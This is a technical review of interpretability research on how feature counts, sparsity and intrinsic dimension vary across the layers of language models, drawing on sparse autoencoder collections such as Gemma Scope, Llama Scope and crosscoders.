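F is the number of effective features. It equals D when D latents have equal shares of the activation, and 1 when one latent has all of it. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition as ψ = F/N, where N is the layer's dimension.

Suppose an SAE on a two-dimensional layer has four latents with these totals:

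| Latent | Total activation | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| B | 20 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| D | 10 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Sum | 100 | 1.0 | 1.089 |

The entropy is 1.089, so F = e^1.089 ≈ 3.0 and ψ ≈ 1.5. Adding 100 rare latents that together account for a tenth of all the activation brings the number of latents in use to 104, but raises F only to about 5.8. F gives a rare latent very little weight, while a count of active latents would weight it the same as a common one. This makes F less sensitive to latents that hardly ever fire, but also a poor measure of rare features, the features best suited to superposition.

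Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. The example shows that this can't be literally true, because a layer needs four perpendicular directions, not three, to store four independent features without interference. But F can never exceed the number of latents in use, so if F exceeds N, the layer has more latents in use than dimensions, and some of their directions must overlap. A value below N doesn't rule out superposition, because a layer may have many rare features that add little to F.

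F also doesn't measure how many features are active at once. If the four latents had equal totals, F would be 4 whether all of them were active on every token or exactly one was active on each token. L0 would be 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. F therefore can't confirm or contradict the BERT result, which concerns the number of features active on a token.

### Validation of the entropy count

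To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, each with 20 features and five dimensions, at feature densities from 0.1% to 99.9%. They computed a reference value of superposition from each network's weights. Then they trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations, as they would for a network whose features are unknown. The values measured from the SAEs correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. A rival measure that uses squared weights also worked on the toy networks, but on the SAEs it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

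A high correlation shows that the measure ranks toy networks well, but not that its absolute values are right. The reference values also come from a formula applied to the weights, not from an independent count of what each network learned. 20 features are also far fewer than anyone expects in a language model.

Bereska and colleagues next tested whether F keeps growing with the size of the dictionary. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to decide whether a selected group of four bits, out of three such groups, contains an odd number of ones. They varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the layer's width. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, F reached a plateau. At 0.01 it kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting, and at 10 the SAE suppressed the features. So F can be stable, but only if the penalty is in the right range, and the result comes from a task with few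 features to find. They advise comparing F only between networks measured with identical settings.

They also tested networks that reverse or sort a sequence, tasks in which superposition should be difficult. They built these networks with Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into transformer weights. The reversal network used 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. As the researchers compressed it into fewer dimensions, ψ rose from 0.3 to about 1, after which the network began to fail and ψ stopped rising. They think this is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, as in the toy networks trained on dense features, but they did not measure density here.

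### The profile of Pythia-70M

EleutherAI's Pythia-70M is a six-layer language model with a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and ran them on 20,000 short texts. The number of effective features grew in the early layers and peaked in the second layer's MLP (MLP 1, counting from 0). It then fell through the middle layers, rose again, and dropped at the end.

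The paper gives two incompatible figures for the peak. According to the main text, about 21,000 latents in MLP 1 were active at least once, which reduced to 5,600 effective features. The graph's caption gives 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons. The layer has 512 neurons, so the ratio of 20 fits 10,000 features (19.5 times) but not 5,600 (10.9 times). However, the main text also gives the compression as 20 times, a few lines after the figure of 5,600. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 5,600 may come from a different run or an earlier version of the analysis.

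Either figure is far above 512, so on this measure MLP 1 is in strong superposition. But the ratio is uncertain by a factor of nearly two, even before accounting for the SAE's own errors. The ratio also counts the MLP's 512 output dimensions as "neurons". Dividing by the 2,048 neurons inside the MLP would instead give about 3 or 5.

The shape of the curve may be more reliable than its height, because all the SAEs have the same number of latents. But the number of active latents can still differ. If the SAE for MLP 1 uses more active latents than the others to reconstruct its activations, its activation may be spread more evenly, which would raise F without any difference in the network. With six layers, each turn in the curve is also based on only one or two measurements. Bereska and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

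Another of their results shows that F can be far from a literal count. MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. But each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream should usually contain at least as many features as the MLP output. F is probably lower for the stream because it weights latents by their activation. If a few directions in the stream are very strong, they take a large share of the total activation and lower F, even though the weaker features are still there.

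### Intrinsic dimension across depth

Bereska and colleagues point out that their curve resembles those in studies of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can specify a data point, at least approximately, within its neighbourhood. A tangled thread in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it. Activations may likewise lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer.

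A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume within a radius r grows as rᵈ. If points have roughly constant density nearby, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value t is

P(r₂/r₁ > t) = t⁻ᵈ.

On a line, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, about one point in 1,000 does. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, fitting the dimension to the observed ratios r₂/r₁ gives the estimate d̂ = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁) for n points. This method needs no dictionary, so it doesn't require choosing a width, penalty or L0.

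Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied this approach to image classifiers. The intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in a layer. It rose in the early layers and fell steadily towards the output. This pattern did not appear in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels, and linear methods such as principal component analysis did not detect it. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately.

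Valeriani and colleagues found a similar early peak in dimension in transformers. In ESM-2 models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 within the first third of the layers. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for much of the network before the final rise. In image GPT, which predicts the next pixel, the peak was also early, and the two larger models had a second, shallower peak near the end. The low-dimension region after the first peak was where nearby activations were most likely to belong to images of the same class or to related proteins.

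The most detailed study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). They fed sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks to five models with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream at the last token. Their estimator extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT 6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the last layer.

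The main peak appears to depend on language processing. The dimension stayed low in every layer when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and untrained models had no peak. As the dimension rose, small classifiers trained on the activations got worse at recovering a sentence's length but became good at detecting swapped words and other faults of syntax or meaning. The peak also tended to begin earlier in models with lower prediction error (a rank correlation of 0.65, across only 15 combinations of model and text collection).

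Dimension in the late layers depends heavily on the task. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) plots dimension by layer for six Llama and Mistral models, measured at the last token of multiple-choice questions. In the early layers, the curves were similar however many worked examples the prompt contained. They separated from the middle layers onwards, and the dimension was lower when the last layers grouped the questions more clearly by answer. The paper suggests that a model needs fewer features once it has begun to encode the answer letter. Deng and colleagues explained their BERT results in a similar way, but here the explanation applies to next-token models and a prompt with a few possible answers, whereas ordinary text usually allows many more continuations.

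### How dimension changes with model size

Intrinsic dimension grows much more slowly than width. Between the smallest and largest ESM-2 models that Valeriani and colleagues studied, width increased by a factor of 5.3 and peak intrinsic dimension by a factor of 1.6. Cheng and colleagues found a higher peak in larger Pythia models, but most of the increase came between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the peak was only slightly higher at 12 billion. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no growth across six models, including GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 2,048. The peak was always about 19 to 22, or 1–3% of the width.

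The disagreement may come from the range of model sizes or from the estimators, since the 2026 paper uses TwoNN and Cheng and colleagues use more distant neighbours. None of the results suggests that doubling a model's width doubles its dimension. This resembles the slow growth in active features that Deng and colleagues found in embeddings, but doesn't confirm it, because dimension and the number of active features can vary separately.

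### Problems with the estimates

The dimension estimated from neighbouring points can rise even when the true dimension doesn't. According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), Schulte and Rügamer proved that dimension, under two standard mathematical definitions, can't increase through a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A network layer of this kind can flatten or fold a surface, but it can't create new independent directions of variation. A rising estimate may instead reflect changes in the relative distances between points.

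*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a simple example of how a layer can change the estimated dimension of data. If the layer multiplies one coordinate by a large factor, the points spread out along that direction, and a finite sample looks one-dimensional even though the other coordinates still vary. If a later layer shrank that coordinate, the estimated dimension would rise again.

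In image classifiers, the number of units also changes from layer to layer, so *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the dimension curves with the width of each layer. Width can't explain the peaks that Cheng and colleagues found, because the residual stream has the same width at every layer.

The theorem doesn't rule out a real increase in dimension in the experiment either. The experiment measured only the last token's vector, which depends on one token before the first layer. Attention then adds information from the rest of the sequence. The later vector is therefore a function of all the tokens' initial vectors, not just the last one's, so its true dimension can grow. But mixing in other tokens isn't enough to produce the peak, because attention also does this with shuffled text, where the dimension stayed low.

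### Why a dimension is not a feature count

A layer with N dimensions can't have an intrinsic dimension above N, however many features it represents. An intrinsic dimension of 20 in a layer of width 4,096 therefore doesn't mean the layer has 20 features or no superposition.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and exactly one is active on each token, at varying strength. The activations then lie on 1,000 separate lines that meet at the origin. Near almost any point, a single number describes the data, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If 15 features were active on each token and their strengths varied independently, the dimension would be 15. In this idealised case, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of features active on each token and doesn't depend on the total number of features.

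Dimension is therefore closer to density than to count, but dimension and density can differ for real features. If 15 active features always rise and fall together, one coordinate describes them all. Features that are only ever on or off produce isolated points, whose true dimension is 0. If one feature's direction bends as its value changes, the surface has a single dimension, but an SAE may need many latents to cover it. The estimate also depends on which neighbours the sample contains. In a small sample, an activation's nearest neighbour may have quite different features active.

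### Whether the peaks fall at the same depth

The table below expresses each peak as a share of the model's layers.

| Study | Model | Quantity | Location of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | BERT, 2 to 8 layers | Active features, weighted by strength | Between the first and last layers |
| Bereska and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Effective features, highest in an MLP output | 17–33% |
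| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, proteins | Intrinsic dimension | First third |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four models of 7–8B parameters | Intrinsic dimension | About 20–60% |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT 6.7B | Intrinsic dimension | About 53–72% |

Peaks before the last layers are common, but their positions match only loosely. Effective features peak at MLP 1 of Pythia-70M, which is near the start of the range where the dimension estimates peak for four of the language models and well before the range for OPT. The dimension estimates for these language models come from the residual stream, whereas the peak in effective features comes from a single MLP's output. If a sublayer adds many features early, the stream could peak later as the new features accumulate.

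The two peaks may also reflect different kinds of processing. MLP 1 of Pythia-70M is roughly where *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found models joining word fragments. Such a layer could have many effective features, few of them active on any one token. The peak in dimension coincides with the loss of surface details such as sentence length and the appearance of features for syntax and meaning, many of which can vary on the same token. If so, an early peak in feature count and a later one in the number of active features could both be real. Testing this would require measuring effective features, L0 and intrinsic dimension at the same sites of one model on the same text, which none of these studies did.

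## Dictionaries trained on every layer of larger models

The layer profiles for BERT and Pythia-70M come from models with at most eight layers. Larger language models have dozens, and three public collections contain dictionaries for every layer of such models. When one team trains all the dictionaries in a collection with the same method and text, differences between layers are less likely to come from differences in training. Dozens of layers also provide enough data points to show where feature density or count starts to rise or fall.

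Lieberum and colleagues built the first of these collections, Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 TopK dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The teams fixed different quantities in advance, which determines what a comparison between layers can show.

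| Collection | Latents per dictionary, at every layer | Fixed in advance | Free to differ between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 16,384 and 65,536 (2B); 16,384 and 131,072 (9B) | Width and penalty | L0 and fidelity |
| Llama Scope | 32,768 and 131,072 | Width and an L0 of 50 | Fidelity |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,384 and 262,144 | Width and L0 targets of 10 and 100 | Fidelity |

### What L0 means at an equal penalty

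Deng and colleagues used the same penalty for every BERT layer, although the layers' activations might have differed in scale. In Gemma 2, activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude, so Lieberum and colleagues divided each layer's activations by a constant that made their average squared length equal to 1. They then trained each dictionary to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents, and repeated the training with several values of λ. At the same λ and width, L0 is an outcome of training, and a difference between two layers tells us something about the layers.

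L0 at an equal penalty is roughly the number of contributions above a fixed share of the activation's squared length. Suppose the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and one latent contributes a vector of length a. Switching the latent off adds a² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λ, so the latent is worth keeping only if a² is greater than λ. At λ = 0.0006, one of the values in Gemma Scope, a latent has to account for at least 0.06% of the average squared length. The rule is approximate because real directions overlap and each latent has a single threshold for all tokens.

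This L0 differs from the number of active features when their strengths are uneven. If a layer has 50 active features that each supply 2% of the squared length, all 50 pass the threshold and its L0 is 50. If another layer has one feature that supplies 90% and 200 that supply 0.05% each, only the strongest passes, so its L0 is 1 even though it has about four times as many active features.

A constant component in the activations has a similar effect. The decoder's bias can reproduce anything that is the same on every token, so the latents only have to explain the variation. If the constant component makes up 75% of the average squared length, a latent must explain 0.24% of the variation, instead of 0.06%, to be worth keeping. A layer with a large constant component would therefore get a lower L0 than a layer without one, even if their features were equally dense. A few extremely large values,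 called massive activations, could distort the scaling in the same way.

Equal scaling also shrinks features carried over from earlier layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that residual-stream vectors get longer with depth. If a feature keeps the strength it had at layer 2 while the vector doubles in length, its share of the squared length falls to a quarter of what it was, and the dictionary may drop it. L0 would then not count some features that are still in the stream. That may be reasonable, because Gemma 2 also rescales the stream before each sublayer, so the feature is weak in the sublayer's input too.

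Within a single layer, L0 changes greatly with the choice of penalty, λ. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the download page for the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, includes L0 values of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304 for layer 2 at a width of 16,384, a 23-fold range. For layer 16 at a width of 65,536, it lists 21, 38, 69, 128 and 244, a 12-fold range. The folder names give L0 but not λ, so the third dictionary in one list may not have the same λ as the third in the other. Anyone comparing layers has to match the dictionaries by penalty first.

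For convenience, Google marks one dictionary per layer as "canonical", choosing the one with an L0 closest to 100. Canonical dictionaries have similar L0 values throughout the model because of this selection, so the similarity isn't evidence that feature density is constant across layers.

### Fidelity at a fixed L0

Gemma Scope also plots fidelity against L0 for layers spread roughly evenly through both models, at all three sites, and describes the results as consistent and smoothly varying. So how well the dictionaries worked did not change suddenly at the supposed boundaries between early, middle and late stages. However, a gradual rise and fall like the one in BERT would also look smooth.

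Llama Scope allows a simpler comparison because its dictionaries have the same width and L0 at all 32 layers. Its 131,072-latent dictionary for the residual stream at layer 15, halfway through the model, raised prediction loss by 0.162. For a Gemma Scope dictionary in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a rise of 0.11, from 2.94 to 3.05. The two measurements differ in dictionary width, dictionary architecture and test text as well as in the model, so the smaller rise doesn't show that Gemma's features are easier to capture.

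The Neuronpedia page also gives this dictionary a score of 0.99 for preserving the model's performance. Wiping out the activations raises the loss by 9.50, to 12.44, and the dictionary recovers 9.39 of that increase. The score is the fraction recovered. A dictionary that did twice as much damage would still score about 0.98. Nearly every usable dictionary will score close to 1, so scores of this kind are poor for comparing layers, and delta loss shows the differences more clearly.

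Delta loss also depends on the model's task. When He and colleagues applied the same layer-15 dictionary to the instruction-tuned version of Llama on chat conversations, loss rose by only 0.090. They think this is because predicting chat text is less sensitive to small errors, not because the dictionary suits the tuned model better.

He et al. tested all their residual-stream dictionaries on the tuned model and found a significant loss of quality only at layer 31, the final layer. Lawson et al. left the last layer out of some of their comparisons because its activations represent only the prediction of the next token. A figure for "late layers" can therefore depend heavily on whether it includes the last one.

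Gemma Scope 2 has the best design for comparing model sizes. McDougall and colleagues gave every layer of every model dictionaries with the same widths and L0 targets. They also trained a larger selection at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. To reach a target L*, they replaced the usual penalty with a quadratic one:

λ(2/L*)(‖f‖₀ − L*)².

This penalty rises on both sides of the target, so it penalizes too few active latents as much as too many. As written, it applies to each token, so it also discourages using fewer latents for simple tokens than for complicated ones. The average L0 and its variation between tokens therefore reflect the penalty as well as the network.

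Fidelity can still differ, but dictionaries with the same settings don't have equally difficult tasks. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 26 for each dimension of the 270M model's residual stream, but only three for each dimension of the 27B model's. An L0 of 100 equals 16% of the number of dimensions in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. If FVU were higher for the larger model, that model's layers might have more active features, or the dictionary might be too narrow. If FVU then fell sharply when the width increased to 262,144 latents, the narrow dictionary was probably part of the problem.

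### Why errors in the residual stream cost more

Lieberum and colleagues found higher delta loss for the residual stream at similar FVU in Gemma 2, and McDougall and colleagues found the same in Gemma 3. The small size of each sublayer's contribution could cause this difference.

Suppose the residual stream has an average squared length of 100, one MLP's output has an average squared length of 2, and both have a mean of zero. If a dictionary for each has an FVU of 0.2, the stream's dictionary adds a squared error of 20 to the stream that later layers read, 50 times the 0.4 that the MLP's dictionary adds. The larger error also affects everything earlier layers wrote, which has no other route to later layers, while an error in the MLP's output leaves that information intact. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the same asymmetry appears without dictionaries, since replacing the whole stream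 with its average does far more damage than replacing one sublayer's output with its average.

He and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B. Their residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than those for other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. The result for L0 means little, since they set it to 50 everywhere. The result for explained variance may partly come from their formula,

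EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²,

which divides by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance. If a constant part makes up 75% of the squared length, a dictionary that misses 40% of the variation has an FVU of 0.4 but an EV of 0.9. Sites with a large constant part therefore get higher scores.

The formula can't explain the difference in delta loss. He and colleagues suggest that features may be spread over the outputs of several layers, an idea called cross-layer superposition. A single MLP would then contribute only a weak trace of some features, which would be hard to separate from noise. The sites also differ between the collections. In Gemma Scope, the attention dictionaries reconstruct the outputs of the heads before a final matrix combines them, and the MLP dictionaries reconstruct outputs that the model has already rescaled. The Gemma pattern has a straightforward explanation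 and is supported by results from two generations of models, but the Llama result means it may not hold for every architecture or training method.

Lieberum and colleagues also estimated how many of the active latents matter for the next token. They weighted each active latent by its estimated effect on the score of the correct token, then took the exponential of the entropy of these weights, as Bereska and colleagues did for their feature count. In the middle layers, the effect was spread over more latents as L0 increased, especially in the residual stream. This pattern appeared not to depend on the size of the language model or the width of the dictionary. The wider spread suggests that at least some of the latents added by a higher L0 influence the prediction, though the effects were estimated from gradients, not measured by switching latents off.

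### How error changes with position in the text

Lieberum and colleagues tracked reconstruction error by token position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with 131,072 latents and a penalty of 0.001. Error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose quickly over the first few tokens, after which it differed between the three sites.

| Site | FVU | Delta loss | Error after the first few tokens |
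|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Similar at all sites | Highest | Keeps rising and levels off gradually |
| MLP output | Similar at all sites | Lower | Peaks at about the tenth token, then falls slightly |
| Attention output | Similar at all sites | Lower | Keeps rising, but almost flat after 100 tokens |

Curves for the other model, layers, widths and penalties had similar shapes. Delta loss was too noisy for firm conclusions, although it also seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens.

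Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text, whereas MLPs do much local work, such as recognising short sequences of words. The low error at the start also fits how transformers use context. The vector for the first token depends on that token alone, so a dictionary has relatively few possible vectors to learn. The vector for the hundredth token can also depend on any of the 99 tokens before it, so many more combinations of features are possible.

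L0 also rose when He and colleagues ran their dictionaries on longer texts. They had trained with exactly 50 active latents per token, then replaced that limit with a fixed threshold that gave an average of 50, which let L0 change on new text. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, eight times the length of the training sequences, L0 was 55, and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. More features may be active when there is more context, but the dictionaries had not been trained on such late positions, so a poor fit could also explain the rise.

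A comparison between layers must therefore measure all of them at the same positions. Errors would be lower on short prompts than on long documents, and the difference could be larger for the residual stream than for the MLP output.

### Firing frequencies in Gemma 3

McDougall and colleagues counted how often each residual-stream latent fired over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, at several depths in models of different sizes. Most latents fired rarely, with a long tail of more frequent ones. The average frequency equals L0 divided by width, both of which the developers chose, so only the spread around that average could reveal differences between the layers or models.

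The developers changed that spread by adding a second penalty aimed at high-frequency latents. When they made it strong enough, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, so these dictionaries lack dense latents because of how they were trained. Gemma Scope had no such penalty, and a cluster of very frequent latents remained at every width tested. Lieberum and colleagues note that other researchers had seen such clusters in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Dense latents can therefore appear or disappear when only the dictionary changes.

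A limit of 10% also rules out a separate latent for any property that holds on more than 10% of tokens, such as "this text is in English" in most collections of text. The dictionary has to divide this information among several rarer latents, put some of it in the bias, or leave it in the reconstruction error. With an L0 of 100, the dictionary must use at least 1,000 latents, since each can be active on at most 10% of tokens.

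The training loss also affects the distribution. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the developers used a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first latents in a dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the later ones. This encourages the first latents to represent common properties. In Gemma 3 1B, the early latents fired much more often than the later ones.

Llama Scope set a milder guideline for dense latents, which was that fewer than 2% of latents should fire on more than 10% of tokens. But with an L0 of 50, there can't be more than 500 such latents, because 500 × 0.1 = 50. That is 1.5% of the narrower dictionaries and 0.4% of the wider ones. Any dictionary with these settings would meet the guideline, so meeting it isn't evidence of how many dense features Llama's layers have.

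### Features that persist through several layers

When each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists across layers adds to the count at every layer where it is present. Llama Scope contains about 21 million latents, but a feature that enters the residual stream at layer 5 and stays until layer 14 may have a latent in each of ten residual-stream dictionaries. The count for each layer is still correct, because the feature is present there. But adding the counts across layers overstates the number of distinct features, and the count at layer 14 is not the number of features that layer 14 computed.

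McDougall and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build dictionaries covering several layers by combining latents from single-layer SAEs. Many of the latents they first picked from different layers represented nearly the same concept. To avoid this, they worked from the earliest layer onwards, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity with the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction, which indicates whether the earlier latent's output would activate the later one. This is good evidence of redundancy, but they don't report what fraction of latents they excluded, so we can't use it to correct the feature count.

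### One dictionary for the whole residual stream

Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream across all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. In their standard setting, 32 latents were active on each vector, and the dictionary had 64 latents per residual stream dimension. They expected a latent to switch on when a feature entered the stream and stay on in later layers, which would make persistent features easy to count.

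They measured persistence by looking at how a latent's activation is distributed over layers. For latent j on token t, the share at layer ℓ is

P(ℓ | t, j) = h_j(x_{t,ℓ}) / Σ_{ℓ′} h_j(x_{t,ℓ′}),

where h_j is the latent's activation. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 2 on half its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half. The variance is zero for every individual token, but for all the tokens together it is 1. The latent works at two depths without ever lasting from one to the other.

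Most latents were active at several layers over the whole dataset, but at just one layer on a given token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which an average latent was active was 54–88% of the variance over the whole dictionary. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the variance for a latent over all its tokens.

Lawson and colleagues also found that the activation vectors at neighbouring layers were similar, which means that much of their content persists. A feature could remain after its latent switches off, so this switching off doesn't establish that features are short-lived or that double counting is less serious than it seemed. The feature's direction might change from layer to layer, which they call representation drift. The feature might also become weaker relative to the growing vector. And since only 32 latents can be active, a few strong new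 features could displace its latent even if the feature's own strength hadn't changed.

The researchers tested the first explanation with the tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer. If changing directions were the whole problem, translated latents should stay active across many layers. On individual tokens, they spread over only modestly more layers. When all tokens were combined, the share fell to 37–41%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. So this simple linear drift explains only part of the result.

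Alternatively, the dictionary may have learned a separate copy of each feature for each layer. Copies with similar directions would give the dictionary many pairs of nearly parallel latents. Lawson and colleagues compared the angles between latents with those in a set of random vectors and in a set that contained noisy copies. The trained dictionary much more closely resembled the random set. This makes simple copies unlikely, but the comparison wouldn't detect copies whose directions had changed substantially.

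Whether latents span more layers in larger models depends on how one measures the span. Lawson and colleagues tried three measures.

| Measure | In larger Pythia models | In wider dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within a latent, as a share of the total | Broadly rises | Rises |
| Entropy of a latent's distribution over layers, as a share of the maximum | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Share of layers where a latent fires on at least 0.1% of tokens | Falls, or shows no clear trend | Falls |

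The last measure depends heavily on the threshold. With 32 active latents, the average latent fires on 0.1% of tokens per layer in the 32,768-wide dictionary for Pythia-70M, and on 0.02% in the 131,072-wide dictionary for Pythia-1.4B. A typical latent in the larger model misses the threshold because the dictionary is wider, whether or not the latent spans many layers. The other two measures don't have this problem, and both suggest that latents spread across layers slightly more in larger models. That agrees with the greater similarity between neighbouring layers in those models.

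The same experiments show how fidelity changes with model size when L0 stays fixed and the dictionary grows with the residual stream.

| Model | Latents | FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32,768 | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 49,152 | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 131,072 | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 131,072 | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 49,152 | 0.093 | 0.759 |
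| Gemma 2 2B | 147,456 | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 196,608 | 0.299 | 0.347 |

Across the Pythia models, 32 active latents left about a tenth of the variance unexplained, regardless of model size. If larger models had many more strong features active at once, 32 active latents should have explained less of the variance, unless the wider dictionaries compensated by learning more specialised latents. Larger models could still have more weak features, since these contribute little to the variance.

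The last two rows show why FVU is a poor measure for comparing model families. Llama's dictionary missed more of the variance than Gemma's but damaged predictions less than a quarter as much. Training may also explain part of Gemma's result. Its dictionary improved more slowly than the others, and its delta loss stayed high even though the researchers trained it for about 2.5 times as long.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

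A single SAE for all layers still gives each latent only one direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each layer, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research update they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder reads activations from several layers together and reconstructs all of them from the same set of active latents.

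McDougall and colleagues trained a version they call weakly causal, in which latent i reads from a single layer sᵢ and can write only to that layer and later ones:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x_{sᵢ} + bᵢ)

x̂_ℓ = Σ_{i: sᵢ ≤ ℓ} fᵢ d_{i,ℓ} + c_ℓ

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, d_{i,ℓ} is its decoder direction at layer ℓ, and sᵢ is the layer where it starts. The lengths of the decoder directions show how many layers the latent lasts. A feature that lasts for ten layers needs only one latent with ten decoder directions, even if the feature's direction changes between layers. The released crosscoders cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at the same four relative depths as the larger selection of SAEs.

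A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each latent reads the residual stream just before one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones. If three successive MLPs all strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders would use at least three latents for it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 270M and 1B.

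For the 1B model, they compared both kinds of transcoder on one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", using a method from Anthropic that builds a graph of the latents responsible for a prediction. The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the total influence, as one would expect if separate transcoders duplicate some features. This matches earlier findings from Anthropic, but the size of the reduction on one prompt can't be generalised to a whole model.

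The number of latents also depends on whether the transcoder has a skip connection, a learned matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output. The skip connection handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents only have to represent the rest. Skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 for both kinds of transcoder. A transcoder without a skip connection can therefore appear to need more features for the same MLP.

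### Where active latents start

If a dictionary covers several layers and training can distribute a fixed number of active latents freely among them, the distribution shows where they are most useful. Separate dictionaries can't provide this measurement. McDougall and colleagues mention briefly, while explaining their training code, that the number of active latents rose through the network and dropped near the end. They give no figures per layer and don't say whether the pattern was the same in every model.

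The L0 targets for cross-layer transcoders were 50 and 150. The description of the code implies that these are totals over all layers. If so, Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, averages about two or six active latents starting at each layer. The separate transcoders have 10 or 100 at every layer by design. The difference can't all be attributed to double counting, because the two kinds of dictionary may differ in fidelity. A fair estimate of double counting would require adjusting L0 until both kinds predicted the MLP outputs equally well, and then comparing the totals.

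The drop near the end may come partly from the design of these dictionaries. A latent that starts at the last layer can reduce the error only there, while one that starts earlier can reduce it at many layers. With a limited number of active latents, training should favour the earlier ones, even if the last layers compute just as many new features. But this preference is strongest for the first layers, so it can't explain why the number of latents starting at each layer rises with depth. The rise is therefore better evidence about the network than the drop is.

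The overall shape matches the rise and fall that Deng and colleagues found in BERT. However, they counted every feature active in a layer, including those present from the start, whereas the Gemma 3 figures include only the latents that start at each layer. If more new features appear at each successive layer and old ones remain, the total in the residual stream should rise more steeply than the number of new ones. If later layers remove old features as quickly as new ones appear, the total could stay flat.

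## What the learned features respond to at each depth

Latents for single words are most concentrated at the model's input, language-specific latents in the middle and late layers, and dense latents in the last two layers. The count of each type depends heavily on the test researchers use to decide what a latent responds to. The mix of latents in a layer could explain part of its feature count and density, because latents fire at very different rates. In GPT-2 small, one latent responds to "Manhattan" and fires on about 1 token in 9,000. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, another affects the scores of next tokens beginning with T and fires on 16% of tokens.

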